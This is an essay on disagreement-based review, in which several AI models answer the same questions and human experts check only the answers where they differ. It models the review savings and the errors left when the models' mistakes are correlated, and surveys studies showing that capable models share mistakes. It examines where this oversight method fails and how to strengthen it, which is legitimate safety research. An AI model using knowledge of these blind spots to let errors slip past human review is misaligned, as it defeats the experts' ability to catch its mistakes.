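# Whether disagreement among capable models can concentrate scarce expert oversight

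## Reviewing only the cases on which models disagree

Disagreement-based review rations expert attention over the output of AI models. Two or more models answer the same question separately. The operator accepts answers that match and sends the rest to a human expert, who decides. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when people cannot check everything the systems produce.

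Definitions of scalable oversight differ on whether the problem is that there is too much output to check or that the output is too hard for the people checking it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) addresses the first problem. In its running example, an office-cleaning robot would ideally be judged by a user who had spent a few hours looking over the result. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so designers substitute signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and these track the user's wishes only roughly. The task is then to make the best use of a "limited oversight budget", for instance by letting the learner request feedback on the episodes from which it would learn most. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines the problem as how to supervise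 systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), a talk on work at Google DeepMind, describes a crossing point after which human supervision can no longer cope with what models generate.

Sending experts only the cases on which models disagree addresses the shortage of expert time. It helps with the limits of expert ability only to the extent that an expert who sees two conflicting answers can tell which is right, and that probably gets harder as models improve.

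### Why expert attention is scarce

An operator can double the number of answers a model produces by running it on twice as many processors, but doubling the number of people qualified to check those answers takes years of training, and the new people work no faster than the old ones. Medicine had a similar problem before language models existed. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, attribute the relative shortage of radiologists in industrialised countries to the growing number of images.

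Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, tracked code changes in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor increased their code submissions by 183%. A second person still reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the 2024 rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes with traces of AI use. For the 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the share of changes with any human review dropped below 30%.

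Comments are a rough proxy for attention, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only "suggestive". Tidier or more repetitive code would also draw fewer comments. But it seems right to take seriously their broader point that the volume of work can overwhelm expert oversight long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to understand.

When experts can't read every answer, someone has to choose which ones they read. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) frames oversight of AI agents as the allocation of limited human attention. Any rule for calling in a person has to balance the delay and the demand on their attention against the risk of an irreversible mistake. The simplest rule is to read a random sample, but this becomes wasteful as models get good. If a model gets one answer in twenty wrong, the expert reads twenty answers, on average, for every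 mistake found. Running a second model takes only computing power, and comparing its answers with the first model's might help the expert decide which ones to check.

### The procedure on twenty medical questions

Suppose a hospital wants answers to 20 multiple-choice questions on drug safety, each with four options and one right answer. Two models answer all 20 separately. Two or more models used this way are usually called a *committee*. A short program compares their answers and finds that they agree on 14 questions and disagree on 6, so the *disagreement rate* is 30%. The hospital's pharmacologist reads those 6 and picks the right option for each, which may be one that neither model chose. The hospital uses the models' answers to the other 14, the *agreed cases*, without expert review.

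Each question has one of four outcomes. The hospital cannot tell which, because it does not have the right answers, but someone with an answer key might find this:

| Outcome | Questions | Do the answers match? | Does the expert see the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 13 | Yes | No |
| Only the first model wrong | 3 | No | Yes |
| Only the second model wrong | 2 | No | Yes |
| Both models wrong | 2 | On one question yes, on the other no | Only the one with differing answers |

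The first model got 5 questions wrong and the second got 4. If the pharmacologist makes no mistakes, the hospital ends up with 19 right answers out of 20 after only 6 expert readings. The remaining mistake is a *shared error*, a question on which both models chose the same wrong option, so even a careful review of the six disputed questions would not have exposed it.

The last row splits in two because the questions have four options. Two models that are both wrong can choose different wrong options, and the expert then reviews the case just as if one of them had been right. A pharmacologist instructed only to pick between the models' answers would have to choose a wrong one. With yes-or-no questions there is only one way to be wrong, so every question that both models get wrong is a shared error, and two mistakes would have escaped review in the example.

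Wrong answers have much more room to diverge on open-ended questions, but then someone has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same. Right answers can also diverge. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested disagreement-based review on transcripts of mathematics tutoring, where the task was to label what the tutor was doing in each utterance. The experts had settled on more than one label for 6.1% of the utterances in the test set. Two models could label such an utterance differently without either being wrong, and an expert reviewing it would then have no error to correct.

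The scheme's weak point is the shared error, which research on settling disagreements can easily leave out. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has two models work through a dispute to help a weaker judge. It covers only instances where the models start from different answers and one of the two is right, which correspond to the second and third rows of the table. Even then, the models can talk each other into the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap", and they assume that the judge will nearly always accept an answer on which both models have converged. The hospital likewise accepts the models' answers in its 14 agreed cases.

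There is reason to expect models to share errors in medicine. Bowman and colleagues consider a similar method, in which people without medical training question a single model in many different ways and accept only the advice it gives consistently. They warn that this might not always work, because language models have been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, including much that is inaccurate, dated or debunked. A model that has learned a debunked claim may repeat it consistently, and a second model with similar training data may repeat it too.

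### Two uses for a verdict

The hospital can use the pharmacologist's six verdicts to correct the output, replacing each disputed answer before anyone acts on it. A developer can also use them as labels (answers treated as correct) for particular questions when training or measuring models. An operator can do both, but a correction fixes only one case and must arrive before someone needs the answer. A label can arrive weeks later and still improve thousands of future answers, or damage them if the expert was wrong.

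The larger difference is in what happens to the cases on which the models agree. An operator correcting output sends these out as finished answers, so every shared error reaches a user. A developer collecting training labels can leave them out and lose only what a model might have learned from them. For measurement, the problem is that disputed questions are harder than the rest. In the example, the second model is right on 16 of the 20 questions but on only 3 of the 6 disputed ones. A score from the disputed questions alone would make it look much worse than it is, and would not count shared errors.

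He and colleagues had six models from six companies label 6,595 tutoring utterances using an early version of a codebook, the written rules that define each label. They then selected 120 utterances on which the models disagreed. Two experts labelled 60 each and explained their choices, without seeing any model's answer. Each expert spent a little under three hours on this. A language model then rewrote the codebook based on their explanations. When the six models applied the new codebook to a separate test set, their combined labels matched the experts' in 64.9% of cases, compared with 53.4% for the early codebook and 57.8% for a version that the experts had refined by hand over six months.

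The experts had therefore read fewer than 2% of the utterances, and the benefit extended to cases they never saw. The three hours somewhat understate the time the method would normally take, since the same two experts had already finished six months of work on the project and knew the material thoroughly. The result also comes from a single project with two experts.

### Where the idea comes from

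In machine learning the idea goes back to active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several learners on the same examples and then requesting the label of an input that half of them classify one way and half the other. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) analysed the version with two members. The algorithm draws unlabelled examples at random, discards those on which the two members agree, and requests labels for the rest, which it adds to the training set. The paper proved that for certain classes of problem the error falls exponentially with the number of labels, so each tenfold reduction in error takes about the same number of additional labels. With randomly chosen examples, the error in the simplest of these problems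 falls only in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so a tenfold reduction takes ten times as many. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) applied the approach to probabilistic classifiers, using committees of two or more and a graded measure of disagreement.

These proofs rest on assumptions that language models do not meet. They assume that the teacher never errs and that the committee members are drawn at random from all the rules that fit the labels so far. They also assume that the true rule is always in that set and, as far as the learner can tell, is just another random draw from it. Two members then disagree with each other, on average, exactly as often as either disagrees with the truth, so the disagreement rate is an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Nothing guarantees this for two commercial language models.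 If they share a false belief, they will disagree less often than they err, and an operator who watches only the disagreement rate will overestimate their accuracy.

Medicine began using disagreement to correct errors independently, and at an earlier date. Geijer and Geijer recount that in the late 1940s, investigators comparing four image formats for mass tuberculosis screening by chest X-ray found that readers differed from one another more than the formats did. The investigators recommended that at least two people read every film independently. Breast cancer screening in the Netherlands works this way now. According to *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, two readers examine every mammogram, and a discrepancy leads to a second look, a discussion between the two, or a third reader.

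*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping a human judge decide by having two AI agents answer a question and then argue before the judge. The agents may debate even when they give the same answer, so the original design does not use disagreement to select questions for review. Because people might lack the time to judge every debate, the paper also proposed training a model to predict the human verdict. Another way to save the judge's time is to ask for a verdict only on questions where the agents' answers differ.

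The tutoring transcripts provide some evidence of how well disagreement guides review when the assumptions of the 1990s proofs don't hold. He and colleagues scored the six models' combined labels on a scale from 0 to 1. With the early codebook, the score was 0.295 across the ten labels with the most disagreement and 0.660 across the ten with the least. Disagreement did identify the harder labels, but even the least disputed ones scored well below 1, so an expert who read only the sharpest disputes would have missed many of the mistakes. An operator deciding whether to adopt the method therefore needs to know whether disagreement points to the errors that matter, and whether experts have enough time to review the cases it flags.

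## How many expert reviews are saved and how many errors remain

Suppose a hospital asks two models whether the drugs on each of 100,000 prescriptions are safe to take together. The weaker model is wrong on 10% of the prescriptions and the stronger on 5%. A pharmacist reads every prescription on which the models disagree and, for now, is assumed to make no mistakes. Real experts do make mistakes, and this matters more once models know more than the experts. Without any review, the hospital would use the stronger model's answers and get 5,000 wrong.

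For yes-or-no questions like this one, the two models' error rates and the overlap between their mistakes determine how much the pharmacist has to read and how many errors remain.

### Formulas for two models

The two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and S is the share of cases on which both are wrong. With yes-or-no answers, S is also the rate of shared errors. If the models' errors were independent, S would equal p₁ × p₂.

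To allow for overlap, score each model 1 on every case it gets wrong and 0 on every case it gets right. The error correlation r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of scores. Their covariance is S − p₁p₂, and the standard deviation of each set is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives r, and solving for S gives

S = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

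*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this equation for two models that judge the same claims. The paper counts only false claims that the models accept as errors, but the algebra is the same if true claims that they reject also count.

The disagreement rate D follows by counting. Adding the two error rates counts every shared error twice, and shared errors cause no disagreement, so both counts have to come out:

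D = p₁ + p₂ − 2S.

S cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because the models cannot both be wrong more often than the stronger one is wrong. Its lower limit is zero, or p₁ + p₂ − 1 when the error rates sum to more than 1 and some errors must overlap. Disagreement exposes a fraction 1 − S/min(p₁, p₂) of the stronger model's errors, which drops to zero when S reaches its upper limit.

For the hospital, this gives:

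| Error correlation | Expert reviews | Errors left | Stronger model's errors exposed | Reviews that change the stronger model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 14,000 | 500 | 90% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 10,080 | 2,460 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% | 0% |

Even at a correlation of 0.3, close to the average of 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' outputs, the weaker model is wrong on 49% of the 5,000 prescriptions the stronger model gets wrong, compared with 10% of all prescriptions. The correlation cannot reach 1 because the weaker model makes 5,000 more mistakes than the stronger one. At the highest possible correlation, the models disagree only on those 5,000 extra mistakes. The pharmacist reads them and confirms the stronger model's answer every time, so the hospital has as many errors as it would without any review.

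With more than two possible answers, both models can give different wrong answers, so the all-wrong rate B can be larger than S. The disagreement rate is then p₁ + p₂ − B − S. For the earlier twenty multiple-choice questions, that gives 5 + 4 − 2 − 1 = 6 disputes.

### Fewer disputes, weaker protection

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.3, the pharmacist's workload falls by more than a quarter, but the number of remaining errors rises almost fivefold. An operator who tracked only the workload would think the method was improving.

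If each model's error rate stays the same, each additional error the models share saves the pharmacist two reviews. Suppose only the weaker model gets one prescription wrong, and only the stronger model gets another wrong. If the weaker model's mistake moved from the first prescription to the second, neither error rate would change, but both disputes would disappear because the models would both be right on the first prescription and both wrong on the second.

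The disagreement rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many errors remain. Two models with independent errors, each wrong on about 5.3% of cases, would also produce 10,080 disputes in 100,000, but leave only about 280 errors rather than 2,460. Two much worse models, wrong on 30% and 20% of cases with as much overlap as possible, would produce 10,000 disputes and leave 20,000 errors. Since p₁ + p₂ is at least D, the models' average error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate, but the disagreement rate provides no useful upper limit on error.

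If two models err independently, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates, which is very small when both rates are small. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, built a working system on that assumption to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models from different companies read each page. The system accepts the entries they agree on, and a person settles the rest. A second pair of models and another person do the same, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results. From error rates of 8.7% and 4.4% for the first pair, Yi calculated that fewer than 1 in 250 accepted fields (a name, an address, consulting hours) would be wrong.

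On a test page with 380 fields, the people in the first round had to correct 18% and 26% of them, and only two errors remained at the end. Both came from print that misled several readers in the same way. The surname Taibout was split across two lines, and both models in the first pair misread the hyphen as a letter and wrote "Taitbout", so nobody in that half of the system looked at it. The second pair disagreed, but the person settling the dispute chose the same wrong spelling. The other error came from an accent so faint that it looked like a speck on the page. Yi's models came from four companies, but they were all reading the same smudged page, so errors can be correlated because of the case as well as the models.

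A more unusual second model isn't necessarily better because, as Gorbett and colleagues point out, its errors may be less correlated with the first model's but more frequent. If the hospital replaced its weaker model with one that is wrong on 20% of prescriptions, and the correlation between the two models' errors fell from 0.3 to 0.15, remaining errors would fall only from 2,460 to 2,310, while reviews would double to about 20,400. A more accurate second model would reduce both numbers. If it were wrong on only 5% of prescriptions and the correlation stayed at 0.3, there would be 6,650 reviews and 1,675 remaining errors. Lowering the correlation without changing either model's accuracy would also reduce remaining errors, but it would increase reviews.

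### What a disputed case costs

Counting reviews overstates the savings if disputed cases take longer to review. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) notes that most work in that field assumes every label takes the same effort, although the methods tend to select difficult and ambiguous examples, which may take more. Its preferred measure is the time annotators actually spend.

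Some evidence suggests that the cases models disagree on are also harder for people. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) had two language models judge whether answers to riddles were right. Human annotators disagreed with each other on 27% of the answers that divided the models, 8.4 times the rate on the other answers. If the hospital had two pharmacists read each disputed case and a third read it whenever they differed, a 27% disagreement rate would mean an average of 2.27 readings per case, even if each reading took no longer than usual.

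Suppose a pharmacist takes six minutes to review an average prescription and thirty to review a disputed one. This fivefold difference is an assumption, and the real figure varies a lot between fields. Reviewing all 100,000 prescriptions takes 10,000 hours. If the models disagree on 10% of them, reviewing only the disputed ones takes 5,000 hours, so reviewing a tenth of the prescriptions takes half as long as reviewing them all.

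| Procedure | Expert hours | Errors left | Hours per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 0 | 5,000 | – |
| Disputes only, independent errors | 7,000 | 500 | 1.6 |
| Disputes only, correlation 0.3 | 5,040 | 2,460 | 2.0 |
| Disputes only, maximum correlation | 2,500 | 5,000 | None removed |
| Full review | 10,000 | 0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the method no longer has an advantage over random review. The hospital could spend about 5,000 hours reading a random half of the prescriptions and correct 2,500 of the stronger model's errors, almost exactly what it gets by reading the disputes. A disputed prescription is five times as likely to contain one of those errors as a prescription picked at random, but it also takes five times as long to review.

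Reading disputed cases removes more errors per hour than reading random cases only if a disputed case takes less than a certain multiple of the time a random case takes. That limit is the share of the stronger model's errors that disagreement exposes, divided by the disagreement rate. For the hospital, it is 6.4 if the models' errors are independent and 5.0 if their correlation is 0.3. A higher correlation therefore makes the method harder to justify at any given ratio of reading times, although it reduces the total time experts spend.

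If an expert spends as long on a given case under either procedure, reviewing only the disputed cases can't take more time than reviewing all of them. A dispute can take five times as long as the average case only if disputes make up no more than a fifth of all cases. At a 10% disagreement rate, reviewing only the disputes takes 50% of the time needed for full review if a dispute takes five times as long as the average case, but about 36% if it takes five times as long as an *agreed* case. Selective review takes more time than full review only when settling a dispute involves extra work that an ordinary reading would not, such as review by a second pharmacist or a written justification.

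At a correlation of 0.3, the hospital saves 4,960 hours compared with full review and lets through 2,460 errors, or about two hours saved per error. If the models' errors were independent, it would save six hours per error. If the harm from a wrong answer about a drug interaction outweighs two hours of a pharmacist's time, which seems very likely, the hospital should pay for full review if it can. The best argument for reviewing only the disputes is that the hospital does not have 10,000 hours of pharmacists' time, rather than that the time is too expensive.

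### Adding a third model

Suppose the hospital adds a third model, also wrong on 5% of prescriptions, and sends the pharmacist every case on which the three models don't all agree. If all errors are independent, the three models are wrong together on only 25 prescriptions in 100,000, and the number of reviews rises from 14,000 to 18,750.

The disagreement rate for three models is half the sum of the three pairwise rates. When three yes-or-no answers are not unanimous, they split two against one, so exactly two of the three pairs disagree. Adding a model never reduces the number of disputes or increases the number of shared errors.

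When errors are correlated, the pairwise figures still determine the number of reviews, but they no longer determine the number of shared errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies to language models the classical result that, for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them are wrong at once. In Chen's example, every model is wrong on a share π of cases, and each is independently wrong on a share α of the rest, so m models are all wrong on π + (1 − π)αᵐ of cases. Adding models quickly shrinks the second term but leaves π unchanged.

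For this to produce a correlation of 0.3 between the hospital's first two models, every model must get about 2,240 of the 100,000 prescriptions wrong. The first two models also share about 220 other errors by chance. Adding the third model removes almost all of those 220 but none of the 2,240, and it raises the number of reviews from 10,080 to 12,760. That is about 13 additional reviews for each error removed, compared with 4 for the original pair. Each further model would remove even fewer errors.

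But the same pairwise correlations are also compatible with all three models being wrong together on no prescriptions, or on about 2,320. The pharmacist would have 12,760 reviews either way. To find out which is true, the hospital would need to check the models' answers on cases where it knows the truth. Chen did this for 67 models on a set of mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, around two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations suggested. The models may have given different wrong answers, so some of these failures may not have been shared errors.

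The hospital could also let the third model settle the disputes and do without the pharmacist. If the three models' errors follow the pattern above, a majority vote leaves about 2,750 errors, which is under 300 more than remain after the pharmacist reads 10,080 prescriptions. I don't expect this to hold in general, because it assumes that the models are all fairly accurate and that their errors are independent outside the hard cases. In Chen's tests of 455 groups of three models, a majority vote was on average less accurate than the best model in the group, by 2 percentage points on an easier set of questions and by 10 on a harder one, because weaker models outvoted a stronger one. Still, the comparison shows that even a perfect expert can add little when most of the remaining errors are in cases the expert never sees.

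### When models get better

Suppose both models improve tenfold, to error rates of 1% and 0.5%, and the correlation stays at 0.3. In 100,000 prescriptions, the pharmacist now has only 1,070 disputes to read, and about 216 errors remain.

The better models reduce the remaining errors from 2,460 to 216, about elevenfold. Multiplying the error rates, which assumes independence, would have predicted a hundredfold reduction, from 500 to 5. When error rates are small, p₁p₂ becomes negligible and the correlation term accounts for nearly all the shared errors. An operator who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining errors by a factor of five with the original models and 43 with the better ones.

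Disagreement also becomes a more valuable guide as the models improve, as long as the correlation doesn't rise. About 27% of disputes still contain an error by the stronger model, while only 0.5% of random prescriptions now do. Reading disputes therefore beats reading at random even if a dispute takes up to 53 times as long as an average case, up from 5 times. However, about 43% of the stronger model's errors are still shared, and if the correlation doubles to 0.6 as the models improve, disagreement exposes only 15% of the stronger model's errors.

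The errors that remain may also be harder for a person to spot. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) discusses an experiment in which people corrected outlines of objects in images over several rounds. Later rounds took longer, perhaps because the remaining mistakes were smaller and harder to find. The remaining errors could also be more harmful, and an elevenfold reduction in their number would not reduce the total damage if each one did eleven times as much damage as before.

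Some weak evidence suggests that errors get worse as they get rarer. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored the answers of 21 openly available models to 10,000 factual questions on a severity scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). Among models of the standard "dense" design, larger ones made fewer minor errors, but a larger fraction of their errors were severe. However, this trend reverses if the analysis also includes milder errors, and it becomes statistically insignificant after adjusting for each model's error rate. The largest dense model in the main analysis had only 36 billion parameters, and Wang excluded models specialised for reasoning. I'd put little weight on this trend as a prediction about the strongest current models.

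Wang's more solid finding is that models with similar error rates can differ a lot in how serious their errors are. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Ministral-14B were both wrong on about 59% of the questions, which ranged from easy factual queries to trap questions. But 131 of DeepSeek's 5,324 errors scored 2.5 or higher, the level at which an error would substantially mislead a typical reader, compared with 231 of Ministral's 5,700. Two committees could therefore leave the same number of errors but very different numbers of serious ones.

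### Weighting errors by harm

Medicine has reasonably good data on how much the harm from errors varies. *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate that 5.7% of emergency department visits in the United States involve a diagnostic error and 0.3% of patients suffer serious preventable harm as a result, or about one patient seriously harmed for every 19 errors. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, 52 of 347 patients had a diagnostic error. Of those 52, 9 suffered no harm, 8 minor harm, 30 moderate harm and 5 major harm.

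Those five patients' share of the total damage depends on how the harms are weighted. If a major harm counts as much as ten moderate ones, and a moderate harm as much as ten minor ones, the five patients account for 62% of the damage. With factors of three instead of ten, they account for 31%. An operator who reports only an error rate has implicitly chosen to weight every error equally.

To weight the hospital's remaining errors, sort them into kinds, multiply the number of each kind by the harm one such error does, and add up the results. Suppose 5% of the stronger model's errors are severe, and each severe error does as much damage as 100 minor ones. Its 5,000 errors then include 250 severe ones and do 29,750 units of damage in total. With a correlation of 0.3, 2,460 errors remain after review. The damage that remains depends on which ones they are:

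| Share of severe errors that the other model also makes | Severe errors left | All errors left | Damage left | Share of the original damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, the same as for other errors | 123 | 2,460 | 14,600 | 49% |
| 90% | 225 | 2,460 | 24,700 | 83% |

The error rates, the correlation and the pharmacist's workload are the same in both rows. In the second row, review removes half of the errors but only 17% of the damage. The severe errors that remain affect 0.2% of prescriptions but account for 91% of the remaining damage. A hospital that saw only the residual error rate of 2.5% could not tell the two cases apart.

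I don't know of a measurement showing that models share severe errors more often than minor ones. This pattern is plausible in medicine, where some dangerous conditions are rare and easy to miss. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites rates of missed diagnosis by human clinicians that range from 2.2% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses. A model that learned from those clinicians' records could learn to miss the same conditions.

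Omissions are a particular concern because if two models both leave out the same test, comparing their recommendations shows no disagreement about it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated the benefit or harm of each possible action, and an error counted as severe only if all three rated it so. Individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test.

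Wu and colleagues also warn that reviewing a sample of cases cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures. With the hospital's original models, a pharmacist checking a random sample of the prescriptions on which the models agreed would find an error in about one of every 37. With the improved models, the pharmacist would find an error in about one of every 460, and most of these errors would be minor.

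So it makes sense to choose what the expert reads by potential harm as well as disagreement. The stronger of the original models is wrong on 25% of disputed prescriptions and 2.7% of agreed ones. If both take equally long to read, an agreed prescription is as worthwhile to review as a disputed one when an error on it would do about nine times as much damage. If the hospital could identify 5,000 prescriptions that included all the severe errors, reading the agreed ones among them would add at most 5,000 reviews. In the worse of the two scenarios, this would remove more than 90% of the remaining damage.

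The hospital would have to identify those prescriptions using the drugs and the patient's history rather than the models' answers, because both models have marked the prescriptions that matter most as safe.

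## How often capable models make the same mistake

Most of the hospital examples assumed an error correlation of 0.3. Measured averages for groups of comparable models range from about 0.2 for small open models to about 0.6 for some of the most accurate ones. The models an operator would most like to use therefore tend to have the most correlated errors. Some of this correlation probably comes from wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions, but existing studies do not cleanly separate how much.

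### When two wrong models agree

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One, run by the company HuggingFace, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have nine wrong options, they chose the same one 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

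An expert who reviewed every question on which a typical pair of models on Helm disagreed would therefore see only about 40% of the questions that both got wrong. Random picking understates how often unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong answer, though, because people who write exam questions try to make the wrong options tempting. If one wrong option attracts 70% of those who err and the other two attract 20% and 10%, two unrelated test-takers who both err will match 54% of the time. So some of the matching between models reflects how the questions were written.

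Kim and colleagues also estimated which kinds of pairs match more often. On Helm, a shared developer raised the expected matching rate by only 2 percentage points, but the rate rose from 60% to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared base architecture added 8, and the same increase in accuracy added about 5.

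An operator who pairs models from different companies may in effect be running one model twice. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

### More accurate models overlap more

Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement exaggerates the similarity of good models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this. Its measure starts with how often two models agree, counting different wrong answers as disagreement. It then subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy and divides by the largest possible excess, so independent models score 0.

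Researchers sorted 130 open models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and in all 14 subjects of the larger one. Question difficulty did not explain the trend, since similarity was nearly the same at every level of difficulty. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

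An unusual architecture might make shared mistakes slightly less common. Goel and colleagues tested Falcon3 Mamba, a non-transformer model, and doubted that changing the architecture would be enough. But the instruction-tuned version scored only about 0.06 in similarity to comparable Llama and Mistral models, while its transformer counterpart scored about 0.17. This is only a hint, because it comes from one model with 7 billion parameters. The comparison also matched the Llama and Mistral models to Falcon3 Mamba on accuracy, but not to the transformer counterpart.

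Most of the models in these two studies are small or old by now. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) is the best newer replication. It had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels from RewardBench, a general test of models as judges, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

| Judges | Accuracy, RewardBench | Error correlation, RewardBench | Accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF | Error correlation, PKU-SafeRLHF |
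|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

The three models in the last row come from three companies, yet on RewardBench they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The samples are small (400 and 300 pairs of responses). The 95% interval for the 0.56 is 0.42 to 0.68, and even its lower end is well above the 0.3 in the hospital examples.

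*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a still higher figure for forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but on different questions. The 0.77 figure probably doesn't carry over to questions with a settled answer. If three forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three are off by the same amount, even if 70% was the most reasonable forecast.

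### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most useful data for disagreement-based review. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

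Kohli summarised the overlap as an effective number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of judges with unrelated errors whose average would be as steady as the panel's. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even a much larger panel could not be worth more than about 2.6 votes (1/0.39).

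A follow-up with many more judges supports this. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) put 32 models through the same kind of test and found that together they were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 votes. They also showed that the number depends on what the panel is used for. When they measured how closely the mix of its answers matched the mix of human answers, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly drawn human labels.

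Reviewing only the items on which judges disagree misses the errors they all share. Kohli's nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. A perfect expert who reviewed the other 681 would therefore leave about 29 errors. If the judges had erred independently, fewer than one would have remained.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, an all-wrong rate of 5.1%. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of these, a shared-error rate of 2.9%. The task has three possible labels, and on the other 22 items the judges split between the two wrong ones, which would have sent those items to review.

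The effective number of votes can understate the value of the extra judges. With these error rates and correlations, an average pair of the nine would both be wrong on about 190 items. Adding the other seven judges reduces that to 51, but the expert then has to read 68% of the items. Disagreement exposes about 90% of the errors in the panel's majority answers, so by the rule for reading times given earlier, the method beats random review only if a disputed item takes less than about 1.3 times as long to read as an average one. The method might do better on ordinary work, since Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most.

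### Why pairwise figures can't give the all-wrong rate

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more models are all wrong on the same question, as an example with four yes-or-no questions shows. In both arrangements below, each of three models gets two questions wrong, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one.

| Question | Wrong in the first arrangement | Wrong in the second arrangement |
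|---|---|---|
| 1 | A only | Nobody |
| 2 | B only | A and B |
| 3 | C only | A and C |
| 4 | A, B and C | B and C |

The two arrangements have the same error rates and pairwise correlations, and the expert reviews three disputes in each, but the first leaves one shared error and the second leaves none. A pairwise correlation measures how often A and B fail together, but not whether C fails on the same questions.

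Chen's finding that all 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of problems rests on only 17 of 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and the rate's 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A statistical model that Chen fitted with a separate correlation for every pair predicted a rate of 2.3%. A simpler version with one average correlation predicted 2.1%. The observed rate is about 2.5 times that, the ratio mentioned earlier, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. The gap between observed and predicted rates was zero for a pair of models and grew as models were added, so the problem is worst for large committees.

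Some of the 17 may not be real failures. The best model scored only 83.6%, which seems low for 2026 models on this benchmark, and Chen had already replaced one grading program because it misread long answers. A wrong answer key, or a grader that rejects a correct answer written in an unexpected form, would make all 67 models look wrong at once.

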